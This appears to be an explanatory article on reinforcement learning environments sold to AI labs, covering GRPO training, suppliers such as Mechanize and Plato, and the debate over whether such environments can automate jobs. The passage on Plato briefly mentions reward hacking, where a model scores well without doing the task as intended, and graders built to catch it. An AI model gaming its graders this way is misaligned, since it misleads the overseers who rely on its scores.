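# Can purchased reinforcement learning environments lead to broad job automation?

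## How AI models are trained in simulated workplaces

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting in which an AI model practises a task and a program grades the result. The companies that develop the most capable language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, buy these environments from outside suppliers and also build their own. Many newer ones imitate an office, with a copy of a spreadsheet program, a messaging service full of fictional colleagues, or the accounts of a fictional company. Some of the people who build them expect that enough of this practice will let AI do most of the jobs now done at a computer. Others think that hand-built environments cover too little of real work, or that they are a substitute for the ability to learn on the job, which models lack.

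Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After each prediction, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. This gives the model broad knowledge but little experience of carrying a job through. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tim Lupo, who runs Deeptune, a startup that sells RL environments, told Lazarus (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune's $43M Series A*, that today's models resemble pilots who have only read books and watched tutorials. By this analogy, his company sells the flight simulator. The comparison favours his product, but it describes the method fairly.

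### A pivot table as a training task

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the trade for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They give the example of creating a pivot table in a copy of Excel. Suppose a workbook lists several thousand sales, one per row, each with a date, a region and an amount. The model has to produce a table that shows total revenue for each region.

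The environment is the copied spreadsheet program, the files inside it and the actions open to the model, such as reading cells, entering a formula or running a short script. The task is an instruction ("show revenue by region") and a grader. In this case, the grader is a program that compares the totals in the finished workbook with a reference solution. For other tasks, it may be a set of software tests or a second language model that marks the work against a written rubric. A rollout is one complete attempt, from first reading the sheet to saving the file. One copy of the spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, but suppliers use these terms loosely, and some use "environment" to mean a container that holds a single task.

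Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Spreadsheet-RL*, built a training environment with real Excel. They collected 18,855 discussion threads from an online Excel forum, where people post a workbook and ask for help with it, and filtered them down to 5,928 tasks. Each task has a starting workbook, an instruction and a finished workbook, which a coding agent produced using the forum's answers. The grader recalculates the model's file in Excel and awards a point only if every cell in the designated range matches the finished workbook, with a small tolerance for numbers.

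Each rollout also gets its own copy of the files, so many attempts can run in parallel without overwriting one another. Work is replayable if it can be reset to the same starting point and attempted many times in parallel. Building a pivot table easily meets this definition, but negotiating with an actual customer does not.

### One training step

The best-documented training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced it for mathematics problems. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) describe it in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* as the standard among open developers. The leading closed laboratories publish much less about their methods.

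Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at the pivot table, the number *DeepSeekMath* used for each question. Four pass and score 1; sixty fail and score 0. The group average is 4/64, or 0.0625. Subtracting it leaves each passing attempt at +0.9375 and each failing one at −0.0625. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is about 0.242:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation

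The four passes get an advantage of about +3.87 and the sixty failures about −0.26. The training program uses these advantages to change the model's weights, making the words and actions in the four successful attempts considerably more likely and those in the sixty failures slightly less likely. To keep the change small, it caps how much any one update can gain from a shift in probabilities and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy. The updated model then makes a fresh set of attempts. Chi and colleagues ran 60 such steps, using many tasks.

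The model has to build a correct pivot table by chance, because nothing in this procedure shows it how. The update then makes it more likely to repeat what it did. In the basic version, every word of a successful attempt receives the same credit of +3.87, even the words spent on unnecessary steps. The useful steps become distinguishable from the useless ones only over many groups, because they appear more often in attempts that pass.

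The same formula gives very different weights at other pass rates:

| Passes out of 64 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 4 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 64 | 0 | none |

If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 pass, every score equals the average (0 or 1), so there is no difference for training to use. One failed attempt may have only one cell wrong, but a pass-or-fail grader gives it the same zero as an attempt that deleted the data.

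*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small model on only 190 mathematics problems, each of which it had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The learning signal vanished, and the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model dominated the updates.

Much ordinary training has the same problem. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), which used groups of eight attempts, the smallest model failed every attempt in 61% of its groups and passed every attempt in another 5%. It could learn only from the remaining third or so, where results were mixed. Larger models got mixed results in 44% to 49% of groups. Chen and colleagues had the opposite problem when they trained GLM-5, a strong open model, on coding tasks. On average, it solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, and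 its average score stayed flat.

Buyers therefore care about difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will get at least one success in about 73% of groups of 64 rollouts, but in only 15% of groups of eight. Larger groups make hard tasks more usable for training, but they require more computing.

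A grader can soften the rule by giving partial credit, which separates near misses from complete failures, or by scoring the steps as well as the result. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) lists several newer methods that try to get a training signal from groups of attempts that all receive the same score. A task that is hopeless today may also become learnable once the model has improved on easier ones. Tasks become less useful as the model masters them, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A supplier who sells a thousand good tasks this year will therefore have to sell harder ones next year.

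### Who builds the environments

Specialist startups are the most visible builders of these environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 of them in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some copy consumer websites so that models can practise clicking through them. Mechanize focuses on software engineering and sells environments to laboratories, but does not train models itself. Deeptune simulates the software used by accountants, support staff and the engineers who keep systems running. Plato, which raised new funding in October 2026, pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in customer support, finance or healthcare administration (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Its graders check both the result and how the agent reached it, to guard against reward hacking,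 which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

Older data vendors have moved into the same business. Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Their advantage is that they can staff a project with lawyers or accountants faster than a laboratory can hire them. Scale AI's *RL Environments* reports that nearly half of the company's new data training projects involve such environments. Turing has invented a pillow manufacturer, Cirrus Sleep, with salaries, performance reviews and office gossip, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which cites a report in The Atlantic.

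AI labs also build some environments themselves, which avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities private. Software companies are natural partners, since a company like Salesforce knows the quirks of its own product better than any imitator. Real offices supply material too. Jacobs, in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, describes a firm that winds up failed companies and now licenses their messages, emails and code to AI developers.

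All these builders divide the work in roughly the same way. Software engineers make the environment, while people from the profession being simulated write the tasks, expected solutions and marking criteria. Barber and Denain heard repeatedly that managing these professionals and checking their work is the hard part of growing.

Demand began with mathematics and code because both are easy to grade. A mathematics problem needs an answer key and almost no environment. Software projects often come with tests, and builders can turn a past repair into a task by restoring the bug and asking the model to fix it. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek drew 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub for one of its models. Office work has no such ready-made supply of tasks, so builders have to copy the software, invent plausible records and decide what a correct expense report looks like.

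Barber and Denain found that office workflows were a major area of growth, while one interviewee thought mathematics "might be shrinking". Code remains in heavy demand, and coding tasks have started to resemble office work. A model may now have to follow a project tracker, or handle a colleague's message that changes the request halfway through. The quality of environments varies widely. One laboratory researcher complained to them about a large number of useless environments, mostly buggy copies of websites.

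### Three claims that the debate runs together

The first claim, that environments improve models, is the easiest to support. Chi and colleagues raised a small open model's score on a standard set of spreadsheet problems from 12.0% to 23.4%. Most of that rise came from better instructions and better spreadsheet tools, which brought the model to 19.3%. Reinforcement learning added the last 4.1 points, a modest gain from a short run on a small model. Kourabi and Patel describe a much larger effect. By their account, OpenAI built its flagship models on one base model for 18 months, and nearly all the improvement in that time came from training done after the initial stage of text prediction. This is evidence for reinforcement learning that uses a great deal of computing, but it does not isolate what the environments contributed.

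Environments are the scarcest input only if laboratories run short of good ones before they run short of chips, engineers or new training methods. In its 2025 essay *How to fully automate software engineering*, Mechanize predicted that training would soon be "severely bottlenecked" by too few realistic environments. Barber and Denain more cautiously call them "a key bottleneck", which allows for others. The GLM-5 run gives some idea of what such a shortage would look like, with expensive machines waiting for tasks of the right difficulty, but one experiment by outside analysts cannot establish that the large laboratories face this shortage.

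The boldest claim is that buying enough environments will automate most jobs. Mechanize says its long-term goal is to enable the automation of "all valuable work in the economy". Lupo, who sells environments, told Lazarus that AI can learn anything that people can distil into an environment. Whether this would automate most jobs depends largely on how much of each job people can distil.

Even if the shortage were solved, purchased environments might not lead to broad job automation. Either the environments must cover nearly everything that most jobs involve, or training must transfer, meaning that practice on some tasks improves performance on tasks the model never trained on. Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), acknowledge in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that models trained on narrow tasks currently generalize poorly, and they propose far broader training as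 a remedy.

The environment thesis combines the scarcity claim and the automation claim. Someone can reject the thesis and still expect environments to make models much more useful.

### Automating tasks and replacing a worker

For an analyst, making a pivot table is one part of a morning's work. She also has to decide that revenue by region is the right breakdown, notice that two regions merged in March, get a missing week of figures from a branch, and justify the total when the finance director disputes it. The training task starts after most of that work is done. The model gets an instruction and a file that already contains the data, and there is a correct answer to check its result against.

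Broad job automation means that AI systems can do all the work of most computer-based jobs, without a person in the role to assign tasks, fill gaps and fix mistakes. A manager might still direct the system, as they would an employee. This definition is narrower than Mechanize's goal, which also includes work done away from computers, but it requires far more than scoring well on many separate tasks. Mechanize makes the same distinction in its own field, between a fully independent engineer and a tool that saves engineers time. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes the company's target as a "drop-in remote worker" that plans, delegates and fixes its own mistakes.

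A model can score well on work tasks and still replace very few workers. In GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from more than 1,000 tasks in 44 occupations, experts compare a model's work with a professional's. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that the best model of the time tied or won in about 71% of comparisons. Yet they think OpenAI's own results show experts working faster and more cheaply with the model's help. They also cite radiology, where forecasters expected image-reading software to displace the profession and found that the job involved much more than reading scans. They do expect models to replace workers in short, repetitive work such as call centres. The scores they reported are already old, and radiology is one profession, but even a higher GDPval score would only measure performance on tasks that someone else had defined.

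Automating tasks can put people out of work well before broad job automation arrives. If AI takes over a quarter of the work of each of four analysts, their employer can manage with three, even though no AI system can do an analyst's whole job. A fall in hiring is therefore not enough to show that broad job automation has arrived.

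## The case that environments are the scarce input

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, made the fullest case for the environment thesis in two essays published in May and June 2025. They start by observing that AI models already beat most software engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet engineers who work with them soon learn to keep them on "a very short leash". The models are unreliable, handle long tasks badly and can act alone only within a narrow range. These weaknesses remain even though developers have given the models more data and computing power than any person gets in a lifetime.

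Mechanize's founders agree with sceptics that today's learning algorithms are much less efficient than the human brain. They conclude that developers need better data more than they need a better algorithm, whereas some critics conclude that deep learning, the family of methods behind these models, will fail altogether. The founders cite the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' name for the observation that hand-designed methods have tended to lose to methods that apply enormous computing power to search and learning. They compare the present position to training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on only the text available in 1980, which would have been too little however many chips the developers had.

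### Why varied practice might produce general skill

The founders call the weak transfer of current RL "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem" and describe the environments of 2025 as rudimentary. A person in the model's position would have to learn software engineering with no internet access, a version of Slack that lacks search and notifications, and no chance to work with more than two people at once.

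An agent that practises on one spreadsheet program can do well by memorizing where the buttons are. If it has to use a thousand different programs, it does better by learning how to find its way around an unfamiliar one. For roughly this reason, the founders expect training to favour general skills over tricks that work in only one place as environments become richer and more diverse.

Training would begin with data from professionals doing the job, so that the model succeeds often enough for RL to work. The model would then practice in custom environments.

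In the last and most ambitious step of the argument, the founders expect an agent with enough varied practice to learn in deployment from its own successes and failures, as a new employee does, without a custom grader. Builders would then not have to simulate every job, only to produce an agent that could learn the rest. The founders support this step with a precedent rather than an experiment. Without it, the argument leads to better coding agents but not to the automation of most jobs.

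### The GPT-3 precedent

Barnett and colleagues think RL is at the stage language models were at before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Developers who wanted the best results then trained a model on general text and trained it further for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, and it often beat the specialized models. In their view, RL developers are still laboriously tuning models on narrow tasks. They expect training across thousands of diverse environments to produce agents that adapt quickly to tasks they have never seen.

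The analogy has two weak points. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that people had already written for their own reasons, whereas somebody has to build an environment and its grader. Feedback is also less frequent in RL. A model predicting text gets a signal at every word, as Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken explained on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. In RL, it may get one score after a long series of actions. A year's worth of tasks may therefore teach a model much less than a year's worth of text.

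In the summer GPT-3 came out, people were already arguing over what it implied about environments. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ngo (2020) asked what kind of training environment would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Under what he called the easy paths hypothesis, many environments would push a learner towards general intelligence. Under the hard paths hypothesis, very few would, and even a complex collection of separate tasks might leave the learner with only narrow skills.

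Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because of the history of game-playing programs. Chess, Go and StarCraft had each turned out to require less general intelligence than people expected, and training on them produced programs that were good only at the game. He thought human evolution was weak evidence for an easy path, since only a world in which intelligence evolved has anyone in it to ask the question. He imagined giving other animals brains that had as many neurons as ours but needed no extra energy, and leaving them to evolve for about a hundred million years. He expected most would never do advanced mathematics, because their surroundings would not reward the steps towards it.

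Ngo's argument only partly supports Mechanize. He agreed that environments matter a great deal, but if he is right, having many of them may not be enough. They might need particular features, such as many agents competing with and learning from one another.

One commenter replied that a lack of environments had not caused past failures. Nobody had failed to master Go for lack of a good simulator. Researchers were still struggling with some of the Atari games they already had, so several hundred more would not have helped. OpenAI's Universe, a large collection of games and web tasks for training agents, had failed despite having plenty of tasks. The commenter doubted that the field would ever have enough computing power for its main problem to be finding things to train on.

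Ngo answered that slow progress on existing environments is little guide to what researchers could achieve with better ones. But he conceded that the claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the decades ahead. He proposed imagining that researchers had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computing power. If they would not know what to train on, he reasoned, environments would eventually become the bottleneck.

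Part of that scenario has since come closer. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel described the laboratories as "laser focused" on scaling up RL compute, which might leave them short of tasks. The commenter's objection was fair in 2020, but it is weaker once developers can productively use far more tasks than they have.

Ngo also agreed that GPT-3 had made the environment seem less important than he had thought. Nobody designed text prediction to reward general ability, but it produced a good deal of that ability anyway. This is encouraging for Mechanize because it suggests that breadth can make up for a lack of careful design. But another participant in the discussion thought that GPT-3's architecture was holding it back, and that a better learning algorithm might get to AGI from the same text. If that is right, a developer could buy thousands of environments and still be limited by its learning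 algorithm.

### Ten thousand years of practice

Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice the GPT-3 moment would take. They measure practice by the time a person would need to do each task once, however many times the model attempts it. They start from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, which by their count trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break.

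They put the computing for this stage at about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Matching what leading developers spend on the initial stage of text prediction would take about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as much. If tasks grow in proportion to computing, so does the human time:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | A run with 1,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Five-minute problems | 600,000 | 600 million |
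| Hours of human work | 50,000 | 50 million |
| Years without a break | 5.7 | 5,700 |
| Working years of 2,000 hours | 25 | 25,000 |

The founders put this at roughly 6,000 years and give 10,000 as the likely order of magnitude. These are years of 24-hour days, so 10,000 of them would be about 44,000 working years at 2,000 hours a year.

The distinction affects one of their comparisons. They liken the total to the effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V, and estimate that each took around 10,000 years of human work. If those estimates are in working years, as is usual for software projects, the training run would contain as much work as two to five such projects.

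The calculation can be written as a formula:

human time = total computing / (attempts per task × passes through the tasks × computing per minute of human work)

Barnett and colleagues assume that future developers will use about as many attempts and passes as DeepSeek did, and they admit that they have little data on this. Four times as many attempts at each task would cut 5,700 years to about 1,400. They also hold the computing needed for each attempt constant without discussing it. If a model needed ten times as much, the same budget would cover a tenth as many tasks. The five minutes per problem is also a round guess, and the total is proportional to it. If the average problem took a person 15 minutes, the total would be about 17,000 years.

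Even if all of these are wrong, the number could still be large. Fifty million hours is 600 million five-minute problems, or about 6 million tasks that each take a full working day. The spreadsheet experiment drew 5,928 tasks from the Excel forum. Even if the true figure were a hundredth of the founders' estimate, the current number of suppliers could not reach it by writing tasks one at a time.

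A bigger problem is that the estimate only measures how much practice a developer could use if it devoted as much computing to RL as to text prediction. It doesn't show that general ability would appear at that point. The founders note that a person would need tens of thousands of years to write the text GPT-3 trained on, about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). That total is similar in size to their estimate, but the similarity is suggestive at best, because a model gets much more feedback from text. The estimate is therefore better evidence that tasks could run short than that enough of them would automate most jobs.

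### Replication training

Nobody could have built GPT-3 by commissioning its training text line by line, and the founders think commissioning environments one at a time would be similarly unworkable. They propose replication training instead, in which a model has to duplicate existing software. The internet has a lot of software, so the supply of possible tasks is large.

Each task has a detailed specification and a working reference program. Suppose the reference is a small tool that encrypts files. The model reads the specification and writes its own version. The grader runs both programs on the same files and checks whether the outputs match, so no expert has to judge whether the code is elegant or the customer is happy. The founders would start with simple command-line tools and work up to websites, professional software and games.

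They chose this kind of task partly because of the habits it rewards. To copy a 10,000-line encryption tool, a model has to read long instructions carefully, follow them exactly, notice its earlier mistakes and keep going when something fails. The largest replications would take a person months. An agent with these habits would be useful in many jobs, but it is still unknown whether the habits would transfer to work outside software.

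Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing thorough tests takes substantial engineering effort, because two programs can give the same output on every input a grader tries and still differ on others. In a 2026 job listing, Mechanize offered software engineers $300,000 to $400,000 a year, which suggests that the work still needed skilled people. They also acknowledge that replication is somewhat artificial. Engineers sometimes port a program to a new system or rewrite an old one, but they seldom get an exact specification of what to build.

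The founders' most important concession is in their own essay, where they ask whether replication training will be the last step before AI can do all human labour and answer, "We doubt it." They expect it could produce systems that complete very complex software projects from precise specifications, but not necessarily systems that can manage and plan outside software. They call it a bridge to a further method, which they do not describe. So the part of their plan that would supply tasks most cheaply covers a small part of office work, and the rest depends on a method that nobody has yet invented.

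Mechanize has since released a test that closely resembles a replication task. In GBA Eval, introduced in May 2026, an agent has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). An emulator imitates a console closely enough to run its games, so the original console defines correct behaviour.

### Automating office work task by task

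Bricken and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up RL, reached a similar conclusion in May 2025 without relying on transfer. They argued to Patel that even if progress in algorithms stopped altogether, office work could still be automated, because companies could collect data on one kind of task after another. Bricken thought this would pay even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model", because employers spend so much on salaries. Douglas agreed that current algorithms would suffice with enough of the right data.

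Douglas said an AI system that can take over a white-collar job was "very likely" within two years (by May 2027) and almost certain within five. The people selling environments were much more cautious. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Barnett expected agents that could do any computer-based job in 10 to 20 years, while Besiroglu and Erdil expected them in 20 to 30. Evidently, someone can believe that environments are the scarce input without expecting automation soon.

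Douglas's evidence came from competitive programming and mathematics. RL with clean feedback had brought models to expert level in both, and he said nobody had conclusively shown this in any other field. How well models did depended on whether they had a good feedback loop. The argument therefore extends a result from two fields with clear right answers to all office work, much of which doesn't have clear right answers.

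Patel pressed Douglas on what the right data would be. Douglas described a range of possibilities, up to training on recordings of "every screen in America". A model trained on that much ordinary work might be able to attempt long projects with simple measures of success, such as running a website and being scored on whether the site stays up and whether people like it. This would reduce the need for a grader at every step, but no developer is known to have such recordings, and collecting "enough of the right kinds of data" could be a very large task.

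Patel also asked whether developers would spend a decade building a special environment for every skill. Douglas replied that they face a trade-off between paying people to build exercises that break a job into steps and reward progress along the way, and paying for more computing so the model can keep trying until it gets the final result right. He said in May 2025 that companies were spending more on computing than on people, noting that the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue was far larger than that of the data vendor Scale AI. This shows that developers could partly substitute computing for better task design, which weakens the idea that environments alone limit the pace of progress. Environments could still be scarce, though, because companies have spent too little on them.

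Douglas and Bricken's argument holds even if transfer is poor, as long as the work can be graded and the tasks are cheap enough to build. The Mechanize founders' argument depends on good transfer, because they are counting on practice in thousands of environments to prepare a model for the jobs that nobody has simulated.

### The financial interests behind the argument

Mechanize's founders sell environments, so they gain if buyers accept that environments are scarce. In May 2026, Mechanize listed Douglas and Patel among its investors. Douglas therefore had a personal stake in a seller of environments while working for Anthropic, a major buyer. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Bricken, also an Anthropic employee, was not on the list of investors. Scale AI sponsored the episode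 in which Douglas and Bricken made their argument, and Scale's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises ready-made RL environments for licence.

Mechanize's value rose quickly in 2026. It raised $9.1 million in April at a $500 million valuation, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that by August Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. According to 智东西, the terms being discussed at the time would let Mechanize keep its technology, while Google would get a non-exclusive licence and hire some of the staff.

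Google completed the deal in September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed he joined Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in August.

Google's willingness to pay is better evidence of scarcity than suppliers' claims about their own products. But Google wanted to improve its coding models, and it was hiring people as well as licensing technology. The price may reflect a shortage of engineers who can build and test coding agents as much as a shortage of environments, and it is little evidence of scarcity in accounting or customer support.

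Mechanize's public position changed little before the deal. In May 2026, its website still gave the same long-term goal and directed readers to the 2025 essays for the reasoning.

Patel had money in Mechanize, yet he disagreed when Douglas made the case to him for buying more task data. He said people get better at a job by doing it, and he thought letting models learn out in the world would be more powerful than spending billions on data for particular tasks.

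## The case that pre-built training will fall short

By December 2025, AI laboratories were paying a chain of suppliers to teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) argues that this "pre-baking" of skills is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't. Patel uses "AGI" to mean something like AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, so his conclusion applies directly to broad job automation.

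Patel was at a dinner with a biologist who spent part of her time looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed why anyone employs people. The model would suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist's next small task would need another training pipeline. By his account, a worker does a hundred things a day that require judgment and local knowledge, and these tasks change from day to day. Much of this work is also hard to replay in a simulator. He concluded that training a model in a fixed set of skills could not automate even one job.

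Patel considered two replies. The first was that developers could build all the common skills into a model once, which is more efficient than having every copy learn them separately. He agreed that this makes sense for skills like using browsers and terminals, but thought people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company.

The other reply, from people who expect very rapid progress, was that environments only have to produce an excellent AI researcher, because a million copies of it can then work out how to learn efficiently. Patel found this "super implausible", because the copies would lack a learning ability that children have, yet would have to solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. He added that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model a consultant's PowerPoint skills, and he took the purchases as a sign that the laboratories expect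 models to keep generalizing poorly.

That last inference is weak. A company whose customers want slides has a reason to sell them slides this year, whatever it expects models to be able to do in five years.

### Why laboratories might buy environments anyway

The dilemma also leaves out timing. If models learn to pick up jobs by themselves in 2031, an environment bought in 2026 that makes a model better at bookkeeping could pay for itself long before then. Models that lack human-like learning already sell well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in *Dario Amodei* that the company's revenue grew from about $1 billion in 2024 to $9–10 billion in 2025. These figures don't isolate what environments contributed, but they show that a stopgap can be good business. That isn't enough to defend the environment thesis, because a profitable stopgap need not lead to broad automation.

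A more serious reply is that practice in environments may itself produce the ability to learn. Amodei argued this when Patel put the dilemma to him in February 2026. He said that Anthropic doesn't build environments to cover every skill, and compared the present stage of RL with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's language models of 2018 and 2019. GPT-1 generalized badly because it learned from a narrow collection of text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it for. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression. Amodei expects RL to generalize in the same way as training spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

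Patel asked why companies are still teaching models to use Slack if a model that learns on the fly is already emerging. He also noticed that Amodei was much more confident about tasks with checkable answers, which suggested to him that the models don't generalize well. Amodei replied that Anthropic was already seeing "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to others. He gave no measurements, and his company has a stake in the answer, but researchers can test the claim on tasks left out of training.

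The two men also disagreed about how reliably more RL produces more ability. Researchers have published clean trends for text prediction over many orders of magnitude of computing. Patel said there was no comparable public trend for RL, and cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that RL computing would have to grow about a million-fold to give a gain like that between two GPT generations. Amodei said performance on a wide variety of RL tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Both could be right, because gains on a logarithmic trend can be dependable but very expensive, since each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the training again.

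### How much data a person needs

In June 2026, Patel made a more quantitative argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which is about sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to become competent. He assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to roughly 210 million words by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He estimates that the leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

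An obvious objection is that people also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that counting the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The size of the gap depends heavily on this choice:

| What counts as a person's data | Person's total | Ratio for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Ratio for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
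| Words only | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| All senses, low estimate | 10 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| All senses, higher estimate | 100 billion | 100 | 1,000 |

Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold". It would be that large only if the model trained on about 200 trillion tokens and the data people take in through their senses were not counted. He defends leaving out sensory data by pointing to people who are blind or deaf, who take in far less of it and have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is good evidence that neither sight nor hearing alone explains the gap, but weaker evidence about the senses combined, since a blind person still hears, moves and handles objects.

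Another objection is that evolution pre-trained humans. Amodei made a version of this argument in February, suggesting that a model's training falls somewhere between human evolution and learning within a lifetime because a model, unlike a baby's brain, starts from random weights. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model, since it is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning. If so, evolution explains why people learn efficiently, but developers would still have to find those settings and goals.

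Patel's better answer is that evolution can't explain why each additional skill takes so much data. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but he says developers still hire at least hundreds of experts to teach a model each skill, even though it has already read most of the internet. These experts write examples, marking criteria and explanations of their reasoning. He points to job listings at Mercor and Surge for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

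The number of experts matters more to job automation than the trillions of tokens do, because developers pay to train on internet text once but might have to pay experts again for every new skill. The number of experts is also less well supported, since job listings show that developers buy specialized data but not how little they could manage with.

The idea that data drives progress has some wider support. Patel notes that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its training tricks this way, so the speed at which they catch up suggests that data matters more. Epoch AI also thinks most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data, although it stresses how uncertain the estimates are.

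Mechanize's founders would accept most of this, but they disagree with Patel about how much it will cost to teach each new skill. Their plan could work if broad practice makes each new skill cheaper to teach. But if the thousandth skill needs as many experts as the tenth, developers will be paying for skills one at a time indefinitely. Patel gives today's cost but no trend, so his essay doesn't show which is more likely.

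### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and today's models may still be small compared with a brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Patel estimates that the leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters (weights). If one synapse does about as much as one parameter, a model 20 times larger would match the brain in size and might learn as efficiently.

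Patel replies with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to a large set of training runs in 2022. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable, and A and B are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Because the terms are added, making a model larger can shrink the second term toward zero but does not reduce the third.

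Patel starts from a "compute-optimal" model, one that divides a fixed computing budget between parameters and data to get the lowest loss. For such a model, the second term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the third. An infinitely large model would eliminate the second term, so the third could grow to 1.82 times its former size without making the total any worse. Since the third term varies with only the 0.28 power of the data, the developer could use 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel gives the figure as roughly ten. The same calculation works for other sizes:

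| Size of the model | Data needed for the same loss |
|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 100% |
| 20 times as many parameters | 22% |
| 100 times as many | 17% |
| Infinitely many | 12% |

A brain-sized model would therefore need a fifth to a quarter of the data. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

His limit of ten assumes that the starting model is compute-optimal. Developers often train a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run, and such a model has more to gain from extra parameters. If it began with ten times the optimal data for its size, it could save at most a factor of about 29. That would make little difference to a gap of 50,000, but it would close much of a gap of 100, the smallest in the earlier table.

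The Chinchilla law also measures text prediction, which people are bad at. One reader told Patel that a person would never reach a language model's loss, so loss is an unfair way to compare them. The reader added that models may already beat people at learning a language from material in their instructions. Another pointed out that ability doesn't rise smoothly as loss falls, so a slightly lower loss might push a model past a threshold where it learns new tasks from far fewer examples. Neither reader offered evidence of such a threshold. But they are right that the law predicts how much text a model needs to reach a given loss, and doesn't estimate how many spreadsheet tasks a trained model needs to become a competent analyst.

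### Common office tasks

Patel then concedes that training can be "ludicrously inefficient" and still make money. A person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training. They would reach retirement age long before finishing, and even if they could finish, they could work on only one project at a time. A developer can train a model on the same material and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

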